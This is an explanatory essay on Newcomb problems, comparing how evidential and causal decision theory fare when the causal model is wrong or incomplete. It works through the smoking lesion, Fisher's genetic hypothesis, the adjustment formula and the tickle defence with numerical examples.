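# Newcomb problems when the causal model is wrong or incomplete

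## What is a Newcomb problem, and where does a causal model enter?

A Newcomb problem is a choice in which an act is evidence about a state of the world that the act does not cause. Someone who judges acts by what they are evidence of and someone who judges them by their effects can disagree about what to do, even if both want the same things. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about which of the two chooses rationally. Both choosers rely on a model of how the act, its causes and the outcome are related, and that model can be wrong. The original puzzle hides this difficulty because the chooser is told how the setup works, whereas people facing real choices have to work it out and make mistakes.

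### The boxes and the two arguments

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. As far as they know, the being has never been wrong about their choices, and it has often been right about other people's choices in the situation the readers now face.

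In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the prediction.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
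|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who took only the opaque box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. A chooser who wants money and has no reason to think she is an exception would rather be in the first group.

The case for taking both boxes starts from the timing. The predictor has already acted, so the choice can't change whether the million is there, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of this argument, which goes back to Nozick, with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. A chooser who would trust her advice already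 knows what it is, and might as well follow it without waiting for the signal.

Two-boxers also argue that the predictor's record doesn't show that one-boxing makes people rich. In the same textbook's example, people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but their tickets didn't make them rich. The one-boxers who left with a million already had a full box in front of them, so they chose $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

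This argument for two boxes is an instance of dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that does better than its rivals in every possible state. Dominance can fail when the acts affect the states. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, that not studying is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study, but studying affects whether she passes. So the principle needs states that are independent of the acts, and much of the dispute is about what "independent" means. If the states must be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, dominance doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If *causal* independence is enough, dominance applies and favors taking both boxes. Scientific American (1974) reported that many of the readers who wrote in about the puzzle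 insisted on the probabilistic reading.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions that a story about a predictor must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. The predictor must finish before the chooser gets ample time to think, since otherwise the thinking might influence the prediction. It must also be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately, because a predictor can have a good overall record without any skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time. Neal holds that two-boxing is right in every version that someone could stage with present technology, but he concedes that fifty-seven years of debate have not led to a consensus.

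A Newcomb problem doesn't need boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says the essential feature is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not causally promote. A one-boxer would add that the act is inferior only by causal standards. Two prisoners who think alike and must each decide whether to cooperate, without being able to communicate, face a Newcomb problem because each one's choice is a sign of the other's. So does a person in a medical case such as the smoking lesion, where a hidden condition causes both a habit and a disease.

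### What each theory computes

Write P(o | a) for the decision maker's credence in outcome *o* on the supposition that she performs act *a*. A credence is her own degree of belief, as distinct from a frequency in some population. Write U(o) for the utility of the outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's, ranks acts by the sum, over all outcomes, of

P(o | a) × U(o).

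MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has been right in 99% of previous cases. If the chooser adopts that figure as her credence and values money in proportion to its amount, the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

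So EDT favours one-boxing by a very wide margin. With these payoffs, it would favour one-boxing at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the same sum with one change:

P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The expression do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something sets the act from outside, whatever its usual causes would have produced. Setting the act in this way has no influence on a prediction that already exists. The chooser's credence that the opaque box is full is therefore the same number, call it *q*, for both acts:

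- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 whether *q* is 0.01 or 0.99, so a causal decision maker can choose without having any opinion about *q*.

The formula with do(a) is a fairly late formulation of CDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction between the two theories in 1978, used probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque one would be full". David Lewis in 1981 used dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things the decision maker cares about depend causally on her present acts. She weights an act's results under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis, and she uses the same credence for every act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT, the versions agree in cases that meet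 their background assumptions. The advantage of the do(a) version is that one can draw its causal assumptions in a diagram.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph joins variables by arrows from cause to effect, with no cycles. Add the probability of each variable given its direct causes and the result is a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example. Cheryl suffers from a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it tends to give her migraines, which she very much does not. On days with the deficiency, each of the two has a probability of 0.9. On other days each has a probability of 0.1. She can't feel the deficiency and notices no craving; she just grabs whatever is at hand on her way to work. The graph is

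banana ← deficiency → migraine

and the deficiency is a common cause, a variable that influences both of the others and so correlates them.

The causal Markov condition connects the arrows to the probabilities. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. The deficiency is the only direct cause of the migraine in the graph, so someone who knew whether Cheryl had the deficiency today would learn nothing more about her migraine from seeing her eat a banana. Philosophers say that the deficiency "screens off" the banana from the migraine.

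Cheryl doesn't know whether she has the deficiency, so eating a banana gives her evidence about it. In 100 typical days, she has the deficiency on 20 and eats a banana on 18 of those. On the other 80 days, she eats a banana on 8. She can expect a migraine on 17 of the 26 banana days, or about 65%, and on 9 of the 74 days without a banana, or about 12%. Suppose a banana has a utility of 1 for her and a migraine has a utility of −20. In its simplest form, EDT then assigns an expected utility of about −12 to eating the banana and about −2.4 to abstaining, so it recommends that she abstain.

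An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the graph it cuts the arrows that lead into that variable and leaves every other arrow in place. The algebra is just as simple. The causal Markov condition lets one write the probability of a whole day as a product,

P(deficiency) × P(banana | deficiency) × P(migraine | deficiency),

and an intervention on the banana deletes the middle factor and fixes the banana's value. What remains gives a migraine probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with the banana or without it. By CDT, eating comes to −4.2 and abstaining to −5.2. The banana is a free unit of pleasure.

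Randomised trials use the same idea. When a coin flip determines who gets a drug, patients' education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so any remaining correlation between the drug and recovery can't be due to them.

Newcomb's problem has much the same shape as Cheryl's breakfast. MacDermott and colleagues draw it with a predisposition that causes both the decision and the prediction, and with arrows from the decision and the prediction to the payoff. EDT lets the decision carry information back through the predisposition to the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the decision, and the information has nowhere to go. (Whether this is the right graph is itself in dispute.)

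### Where the model enters

CDT reads its advice off the arrows. To see how much hangs on them, keep all of Cheryl's probabilities and redraw the graph as

banana → deficiency → migraine

so that bananas bring on the deficiency. This graph fits the same records perfectly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models shows, a chain of three variables and a fork with the middle one as common cause imply the same pattern of dependence and independence, so frequencies on their own cannot separate them, however many days Cheryl records. Her causal advice nevertheless reverses. No arrow leads into "banana" any more, so an intervention has nothing to cut, the probability of a migraine is 65% if she eats and 12% if she doesn't, and CDT now tells her to abstain. Knowing which event comes first would help her to choose between the graphs, provided that no further common cause is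 hiding behind them. This is a standard predicament in causal inference, which, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, put it, is about the consequences of interventions and needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for association.

In theory, EDT avoids all this. Its formula contains no arrows, so it gives the same −12 and −2.4 under either of Cheryl's graphs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can estimate what EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same choice and recording what they do and what they get. To estimate what CDT needs, an outsider would in principle have to assign the acts at random, and the predictor could not have foreseen this interference.

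In practice I think it would be a mistake to conclude that EDT is safe from bad causal models.

That recipe depends heavily on the word "similar", because a record of other people's choices gives a frequency, while the P(o | a) in the formula is the decision maker's own credence. To get from one to the other, she has to make a causal judgement that whatever produced the correlation in them also operates in her. Neal builds this step into his definition of the problem by stipulating that nothing the chooser knows, about herself or about the method of prediction, may shift her credence that the predictor got her right, given what she chooses. Real choosers have no guarantee that this condition holds.

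Cheryl's case shows the same dependence. Her 65% came from the graph and its probabilities, not from a record of migraines. If she became convinced that the deficiency did not influence today's choice, she would erase the arrow into "banana", both of her conditional credences would become 26%, and EDT would recommend eating. So a wrong graph can mislead an evidential decision maker too, but only through her credences. If good data from people like her have already given her the right credences, mistaken arrows won't affect her decision. A causal decision maker with the same credences can still be misled by a wrong graph.

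A causal model is misspecified when its variables, arrows or probabilities differ from the true ones. Omissions count, because by the usual convention a graph that shows no hidden common cause of two variables represents that there is none. Five kinds of trouble come up in Newcomb problems:

1. The model may lack a common cause of the act and the outcome, as Cheryl's would if she had never heard of potassium.
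2. An arrow may point the wrong way, as when the first stirrings of a migraine make someone want a banana and she blames the banana for the migraine.
3. The model may ignore how the evidence was selected: if a register lists only people who eat bananas or get migraines, being listed is a common effect of the two (a collider), and they will be correlated in the register even if nothing connects them outside it.
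4. The model may have no variable for the process that produces the choice, such as the decision rule that a predictor has studied.
5. The decision maker may have no single graph to rely on, only credence spread over several that give conflicting advice.

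## What does a missing common cause or a misdirected arrow do to each theory's advice?

In the smoking lesion, the best-known medical Newcomb problem, a genetic lesion makes some people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking does not cause cancer, but because of the lesion, smokers get it more often than abstainers do. Someone who enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether she has the lesion has to decide whether to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, since smoking can't give her the lesion. EDT recommends abstaining, at least if she adopts the cancer rates of smokers and abstainers as her own credences.

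This example has the same graph as Cheryl's bananas and migraines, but philosophers didn't invent it from nothing. Its history shows how hard it can be to tell which graph is correct.

### Fisher's hypothesis

By the 1950s, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had found more cigarette smokers among lung cancer patients than among other hospital patients. The statistician Ronald Fisher accepted the correlation but thought people were too quick to conclude that smoking caused the cancer. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he offered two other explanations. Cancer in its earliest stage, or the inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke. Or a person's genes might influence both the smoking and the cancer.

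Fisher (1958) noted in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that if A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Random assignment would exclude the last two possibilities, but nobody could make a thousand teenagers smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid a thousand others to smoke.

Fisher thought the genetic explanation was more likely than the one from early disease. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported that about half of 31 pairs of fraternal twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about a quarter of the identical pairs, which is decent evidence for an arrow from genes to smoking. The hypothesis also requires an arrow from the same genes to lung cancer, and for this he had only more general evidence, such as the fact that inbred strains of mice differ in the cancers they get. Even if both arrows exist,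 smoking could also cause cancer.

Smoking does cause cancer. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, called Fisher's analysis flawed, and *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports the historian Robert Proctor's suspicion that Fisher was naive rather than dishonest. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find the smoking story confusing because the causal link is real, and replace it with a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens.

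According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation of the link between smoking and cancer because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. In effect, they assumed that their customers would reason as CDT recommends. The chapter points out that EDT would seem to tell those people to quit anyway.

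### The example in numbers

Suppose that 30% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking itself does nothing. Among 1,000 people, the expected numbers are:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (300) | 240 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| No lesion (700) | 140 | 7 | 560 | 28 |
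| Everyone (1,000) | 380 | 127 | 620 | 58 |

Within each of the first two rows, smokers and abstainers get cancer at the same rate. The correlation appears only in the bottom row, where people with and without the lesion are mixed together:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 127/380 = 33.4%
- P(cancer | abstain) = 58/620 = 9.4%
- P(cancer) = 185/1,000 = 18.5%

Let smoking be worth +10 and cancer −100. A causal decision maker with the true graph cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Her probability of cancer is then 18.5% whatever she does, so she smokes:

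- Smoking: 10 − 18.5 = −8.5
- Abstaining: −18.5

Now suppose that she has never heard of the lesion. She knows the rates in the bottom row, and she can't simply leave smoking and cancer unconnected, because a graph with no connection between them would imply that they are independent. She has to put the correlation somewhere. Smoking usually comes before the diagnosis, so she draws an arrow from smoking to cancer. As in the graph where bananas bring on the deficiency, an intervention has nothing to cut, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) is just P(cancer | smoke). Her sums become:

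- Smoking: 10 − 33.4 = −23.4
- Abstaining: −9.4

So she abstains. EDT gives the same sums for someone who uses the population rates. She still follows CDT, but because her model leaves out a variable, she makes the same choice here as an evidential decision maker would.

### Three graphs, one set of figures

More records of the same kind would not have helped her, just as they couldn't distinguish between Cheryl's two graphs. Each of Fisher's three possibilities corresponds to a graph that can reproduce the bottom row of the table exactly.

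| Graph | Probabilities that reproduce the figures | Cancer if made to smoke / to abstain | CDT's values: smoke / abstain | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking ← lesion → cancer | as stated above | 18.5% / 18.5% | −8.5 / −18.5 | Smoke |
| smoking → cancer | 38% smoke; cancer in 33.4% of smokers and 9.4% of abstainers | 33.4% / 9.4% | −23.4 / −9.4 | Abstain |
| early disease → smoking | 18.5% have the disease; 68.6% of them smoke, and 31.0% of the others | 18.5% / 18.5% | −8.5 / −18.5 | Smoke |

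The early-disease graph treats the disease as a single variable, which is present before the person starts smoking and later shows up as cancer. (Someone who prefers to separate the early inflammation from the later cancer will get a common-cause graph, with inflammation in place of the lesion.)

In all three models, 127 people in 1,000 smoke and get cancer, 253 smoke and don't, 58 abstain and get it, and 562 abstain and don't.

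CDT's advice here depends on how much smoking causally raises the probability of cancer, which it does only if arrows lead from smoking to cancer. A decision maker can therefore have the wrong graph and still make the right choice. If she attributes the correlation between smoking and cancer to early disease when the lesion is responsible, she will still smoke, which is the right choice by causal standards.

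Fisher complained that nineteen confirming investigations merely repeated the same kind of evidence. Heavy smokers also get more lung cancer than light smokers, and people who have given up resemble light smokers or non-smokers, but Fisher thought these findings only restated the correlation. He expected that any theory which explained the correlation might explain them too. He had some grounds for this. If the lesion came in degrees, for instance, a severe one might produce heavy smoking and a high risk of cancer, while people with a mild one might find it easy to quit.

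But each finding of this sort adds a condition that the hidden cause must meet, and so does the size of the correlation. Smokers in the example get cancer 3.6 times as often as abstainers. If smoking has no effect, a single yes-or-no cause can produce that ratio only if it is at least 3.6 times as common among smokers as among abstainers, and more than 3.6 times as common if people without it sometimes get cancer. The lesion easily meets this condition, since 63.2% of smokers have it and only 9.7% of abstainers do. To explain away a much larger ratio, a decision maker needs a lesion with a correspondingly stronger link to smoking, and she should ask whether she has any reason to believe in one.

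### What the mistakes cost

A wrong graph lowers a decision maker's expected utility only if it changes which act they choose. The next table gives the expected utility of each decision maker's choice, computed from the true graph.

| Decision maker | Lesion causes both | Smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, common-cause graph | Smokes: −8.5 | Smokes: −23.4 |
| CDT, smoking → cancer | Abstains: −18.5 | Abstains: −9.4 |
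| EDT, population rates | Abstains: −18.5 | Abstains: −9.4 |

An agent who misses a real common cause loses only the pleasure of smoking, worth 10 units of utility. An agent who assumes a common cause when smoking actually causes cancer loses about 14, because smoking adds 10 but raises the risk of cancer by 24 percentage points. The losses are the same if the agent instead reverses the arrow between smoking and early disease.

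These two figures are similar only because cancer is so mild in this example. Suppose instead that cancer has a utility of −1,000. Missing the common cause still lowers expected utility by 10, since abstaining gives up the same pleasure as before and still prevents no cancer. Wrongly assuming a common cause lowers it by about 231. If cancer has a utility of −40, CDT recommends smoking under all three graphs, and neither mistake lowers expected utility. When the possible harm is very bad and the pleasure modest, wrongly abstaining is much safer than wrongly smoking.

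Fisher conceded that a man to whom smoking isn't very important could rationally give it up as insurance against a danger he couldn't assess. He objected to frightening everyone else before the danger was established. To decide how much precaution is worthwhile, the man would have to weight each causal graph by his credence in it.

An evidential decision maker could object to the left-hand column, which values abstaining at −18.5. She would value it at −9.4, because 9.4% of abstainers get cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes a test that might seem fairer. Suppose a policymaker could get a whole population to follow one theory or the other, and compare the average results. In the lesion population, 18.5% would get cancer whether everyone smoked or everyone abstained, and smoking would also give everyone pleasure. By this test, the left-hand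 column is correct. But the policymaker is intervening on the population, and someone who doubts that interventions are the right guide to her own choice needn't accept the test as neutral.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if two conditions hold. The followers of each theory must have correct models of the quantities their theory uses, and the theory must affect people's welfare only through the acts it recommends. The right-hand column shows why the first condition is necessary, since a causal decision maker who wrongly believes in the lesion ends up 14 worse off there than an evidential one who has no view about causes.

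Sjölander also allows for a case between the columns, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking causes some cancer by itself. Suppose that smoking adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. Then 38.4% of smokers get cancer, so smoking appears to add 29 points, and a decision maker who leaves out the lesion will abstain. With the complete graph, CDT recommends smoking by a margin of 5. If smoking added 12 points, abstaining would be right and leaving out the lesion wouldn't change the decision, though the decision maker would greatly overestimate the danger.

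### The adjustment formula

If the decision maker knows about the lesion and has data on it, she can recover the causal probability from records of what people did, without running an experiment. The adjustment formula tells her how:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(cancer | smoke, l) × P(l)

The sum runs over the two values of *l*, having the lesion and not having it. She multiplies the cancer rate among smokers in each group by that group's share of the whole population and adds the results, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 18.5%. The sum for abstaining is also 18.5%.

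Everitt and colleagues write both CDT's and EDT's rules in this form. EDT's rule weights the groups by P(l | smoke), their proportions among smokers. These are 63.2% with the lesion and 36.8% without, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.632 + 0.05 × 0.368 = 33.4%. Both rules use the same cancer rates within each group, so the theories differ only on whether choosing to smoke should change the decision maker's credence that she has the lesion.

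Every term in the adjustment formula involves the lesion. If nobody has recorded who has it, the decision maker can't compute the rates within the groups or the groups' sizes. She needs an assumption that statisticians call "no unmeasured confounding". In the form given in Bulbulia's *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1*, it requires that smokers and abstainers who are alike in the measured variables not differ systematically in how they would fare under each act. The data can't confirm this, because they never show how a smoker would have fared as an abstainer, or an abstainer as a smoker.

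Without the assumption, the data give only a range for what the cancer rate would be if everyone smoked or if everyone abstained. Of 1,000 people, 127 smoked and got cancer. Another 620 abstained, and nobody saw what smoking would have done to them. So if everyone smoked, the cancer rate could be anywhere from 12.7% (none of the 620 would get it) to 74.7% (all of them would). By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone abstained could be anywhere from 5.8% to 43.8%. These ranges overlap, so the figures on smoking and cancer alone don't settle whether smoking harms people, protects them or does nothing.

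Unlike random assignment, adjustment can only balance the variables on record, and it needs smokers and abstainers both with and without the lesion. If everyone with the lesion smoked, there would be no data for estimating P(cancer | abstain, lesion).

Even a complete record of the lesion is not enough if the decision maker has an arrow the wrong way round. Suppose the "lesion" is really tissue damage *from* smoking:

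smoking → lesion → cancer

Suppose smoking causes the damage, which 63.2% of smokers and 9.7% of abstainers develop, and the damage leads to cancer at the old rates. This graph reproduces all three rows of the original table. If the decision maker mistakes the damage for an inherited lesion and adjusts for it, she will again get a cancer risk of 18.5% for both acts and decide to smoke. But the correct risks are now 33.4% if she smokes and 9.4% if she abstains, because most of what she adjusted away is the harm that smoking does. The adjustment leaves her 14 units worse off than if she had never heard of the lesion. She can exclude this graph if the supposed common cause is a gene, since smoking doesn't change which genes a person inherits, but not if it is a scar on the lung, which smoking could cause.

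### Why redrawing the arrows leaves EDT's advice alone

Since EDT's formula doesn't use the graph's arrows, it recommends abstaining under every graph, including the one with tissue damage, as long as the two conditional credences stay at 33.4% and 9.4%. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes of a similar case that it should make no difference to an evidential decision maker whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates it. Ignoring this distinction keeps her from a serious mistake if smoking is the cause. If the lesion is the cause, then by CDT's standard she gives up a pleasure for nothing, because abstaining lowers her credence that she will get cancer but does nothing to prevent it.

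Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, regards results of this kind as reason enough to reject conditional probabilities as a guide to action. If people followed them, he says, patients would avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. He thinks causal models have settled the debate, but that seems too quick. People in doctors' waiting rooms are sicker on average than people elsewhere, but a patient who already knows her symptoms learns little more about her health from booking an appointment. To get the absurd advice from EDT, she must also adopt the population correlation as her own credence.

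Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the theory "naive" when someone takes that step uncritically. More sophisticated versions hold the common cause fixed. If our decision maker learned that she had the lesion, her credence in cancer would be 50% whether she smoked or not, and smoking would come out at −40 against −50 for abstaining. If she learned that she didn't have it, the figures would be +5 and −5. In both cases EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke. (According to the so-called tickle defence, a felt craving can do the same job as a genetic test.)

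Without this knowledge, the naive decision maker abstains, which she values at −9.4. Suppose someone offers her a test for the lesion, and taking the test is not itself a sign of having it. She can foresee that she will smoke whatever the result, so she values taking the test at 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 5 = −8.5. She should therefore be willing to pay a little for the test, even though she knows that both results would lead her to do the same thing.

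The 33.4% may not apply to her. Sjölander points out that if the lesion affects neither which theory people follow nor what they believe, it can't influence whether strict followers of EDT or CDT smoke, because their theory and beliefs already determine what they do. So some of the people behind the correlation must be choosing in another way, perhaps by smoking whenever they feel like it. A decision maker who calculates has some reason to doubt that her choice provides the same evidence as theirs.

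## Can evidential decision theory make up for an unmodelled common cause?

According to the tickle defence of EDT, a person who knows her own beliefs and desires already has any evidence of a hidden cause that her choice could give her. If this is right, she can leave the lesion out of her model, and smoking will still be the right choice under EDT.

### From urges to beliefs and desires

A tickle is an urge, or some other state that a person can notice in herself, through which a common cause influences what she does. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to. Someone who notices the urge learns that she is more likely to have the lesion. She learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she then smokes, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

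Most common causes don't announce themselves with a convenient sensation. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, therefore gave a more general version, in which the agent's beliefs and desires take the place of the urge. (Philosophers call a proposition that describes them a "metatickle".) His argument runs as follows:

1. A common cause can lead a rational agent to perform an act only by influencing her beliefs and desires, since these determine what a rational agent does.
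2. So, given her beliefs and desires, she is equally likely to perform the act whether or not the common cause is present.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. So performing the act tells her nothing new about the common cause, and therefore nothing new about the outcome.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument in probabilities. Let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act. Step 2 then reads

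P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not-C).

Independence is symmetric, so it follows that

P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not-A).

If the act and the outcome are connected only through C, the outcome is also equally likely given either act. The agent knows T, so she uses these credences in EDT's formula, and she would use the same ones in CDT's.

Eells's original defence of EDT needed the causal assumption "only through C". Eells and Sober later defended EDT without it in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, claiming that their remaining assumptions concerned only rational deliberation. Arif Ahmed reached the same result in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) from two premises: the lesion works only through the desires and beliefs the agent has before she decides, and she knows enough about them to make her act irrelevant as evidence. He concluded that cases like the smoking lesion are no objection to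 EDT.

The example from the previous section shows what the defence can do. Suppose that 87.5% of people with the lesion have the urge, and 12.5% of people without it. Of those with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% smoke. All the earlier figures stay as they were, including the 80% of people with the lesion who smoke and the 20% of people without it. But now one can sort the 1,000 people by urge:

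| | Smokers | Abstainers | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge (350) | 315 | 35 | 38.75% | 38.75% |
| No urge (650) | 65 | 585 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 380 | 620 | 33.4% | 9.4% |

If the decision maker knows she has the urge, EDT values smoking at 10 − 38.75 = −28.75 and abstaining at −38.75. If she knows she doesn't have it, the values are 2.4 and −7.6. She smokes in both cases, because smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining, the same margin as for a causal decision maker with the true graph.

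The table doesn't include the lesion. Someone with these records doesn't need to know that the lesion exists, as long as she knows the state through which it works. A causal decision maker can use the records too. If she adjusts for the urge instead of the lesion, she gets 0.35 × 38.75% + 0.65 × 7.6% = 18.5% for both acts, which is correct.

As before, the evidential decision maker needn't decide whether smoking causes cancer. But the defence works only if the lesion affects smoking solely through the urge. If the lesion also made people smoke in some other way, a correlation between smoking and cancer would remain in the first two rows, and EDT would count it against smoking just as it would if smoking caused cancer.

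### How well must she know herself?

So far, the decision maker has known for certain whether she has the urge. Suppose instead that her introspection is right 90% of the time, whether or not the urge is there, and that it reports an urge. Of 1,000 people, 380 would get this report. Among them, 315 really have the urge and 65 don't. If they smoke at the usual rates, 290 of the 380 will smoke, and about 98% of those have the urge. Of the 90 who abstain, only 35% have it. The cancer rates are therefore 38.1% given smoking and 18.5% given abstaining, and EDT's sums are:

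- Smoking: 10 − 38.1 = −28.1
- Abstaining: −18.5

So she abstains, because her 90% introspection has reduced the gap between the two cancer rates only from 24 percentage points to about 19.5.

The act is as good a sign of the urge as her introspection is. A report of the urge is nine times as likely with the urge as without it, and so is smoking. Abstaining is nine times as likely without the urge, so it cancels the report and returns her credence in the urge to 35%, its value before she introspected. To make the act uninformative, her introspection has to be a much more reliable sign of the urge than the act is. With these payoffs, EDT recommends smoking after a reported urge only if introspection is right at least 97.2% of the time. After a report of no urge, about 91% is enough. If cancer had a utility of −1,000 instead of −100, the requirement after a reported urge would rise to about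 99.8%.

Lewis objected to the defence on grounds of this kind. He was willing to grant that a fully rational agent might never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should apply to partly rational agents too. We can also ask what a partly rational person ought to do, and whether her way of deciding will lead her to do it. A person with 90% introspection is partly rational in this sense. By causal standards, EDT leads her to give up a pleasure for nothing, while CDT gives her the right advice however poorly she knows herself, if she has the right graph.

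Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers this sort of objection by arguing that the dispute is about the best versions of the two theories, so it is fair to consider an ideal agent who has all the information that deliberation can provide. That seems reasonable for comparing ideals, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do today and has only a vague idea of why she wants a cigarette. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, also doubts that practical rationality obviously requires such self-knowledge.

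### Other people's frequencies

The 97.2% also depends on the decision maker's smoking following her urge as other people's does. Suppose instead that she chooses by calculating, and that the urge can influence her choice only through the report it produces. Then, once she has the report, her act gives her no further evidence about the urge. Her credence in cancer is 33.4% whether she smokes or not, so smoking has the higher expected utility under EDT, at −23.4 against −33.4 for abstaining. With the same 90% introspection and the same records, EDT therefore implies that she should abstain if she thinks the urge still has an influence she can't detect, and smoke if she thinks it doesn't.

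The forum post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests that many people's intuitions about such cases rest on a similar point, namely that the probabilities in the story may be frequencies among people who never thought about decision theory. The post adds that someone in a doctor's waiting room probably wouldn't bet on her own health at the odds those frequencies imply.

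Eells had already distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected person from beliefs about the particular person who is deciding. But this distinction doesn't show that the correlation disappears for everyone who deliberates. If the records come from people who also deliberated at length, and the smokers among them still got cancer more often than the non-smokers, then someone new who has only thought hard about her choice has no obvious reason to consider herself an exception.

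The tickle defence also limits the smoking lesion's use as a test case. Neal reports Ahmed's remark that a person who can sense whether she has the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, one that could help to decide between EDT and CDT. Neal suspects that the defence is "perhaps too clever" as an account of why nearly everyone thinks she should smoke. People may simply be reasoning causally, with the tickle added afterwards to keep causation out of the explanation. He may well be right about the psychology, but the defence could still be sound even if few people reached its conclusion that way.

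### A lesion that changes the decision rule

A rational agent's act depends on her beliefs, her desires and the rule she uses to turn these into a choice. Step 1 of Eells's argument, that a common cause can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires, leaves out the rule. If the lesion made people more likely to follow CDT, two people with the same urge and beliefs might act differently because only one had the lesion.

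Eells argued that the common cause would have a negligible influence on which decision rule a rational agent followed, because whatever made her rational, such as her training or her genes, would have an overwhelming one. Ahmed also denied that the lesion would work by influencing people's choice of rule, but for a different reason. A realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of anything. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for those people, so a preference for one of the theories couldn't explain why the ones with the lesion smoke more. The lesion must therefore promote smoking in some other way.

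Neal answered both of them in 2026 with a story. At one time, everyone believed that smoking and cancer were correlated but that smoking did not cause cancer. No such correlation existed yet. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some people smoked while others abstained. Researchers later found that a correlation had appeared, but a randomized trial found that smoking did no harm. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The only explanation left seems to be a common cause of both cancer and the choice of decision rule.

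Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here, because everyone in the story is aware of the supposed correlation. Neal points out that Eells's argument needs everyone in the story to have settled on the correct decision theory, not just to be sensible and try to be rational. The long debate over Newcomb's problem is good evidence that careful people can fail to do this for decades. Neal admits that his story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more so than the usual one.

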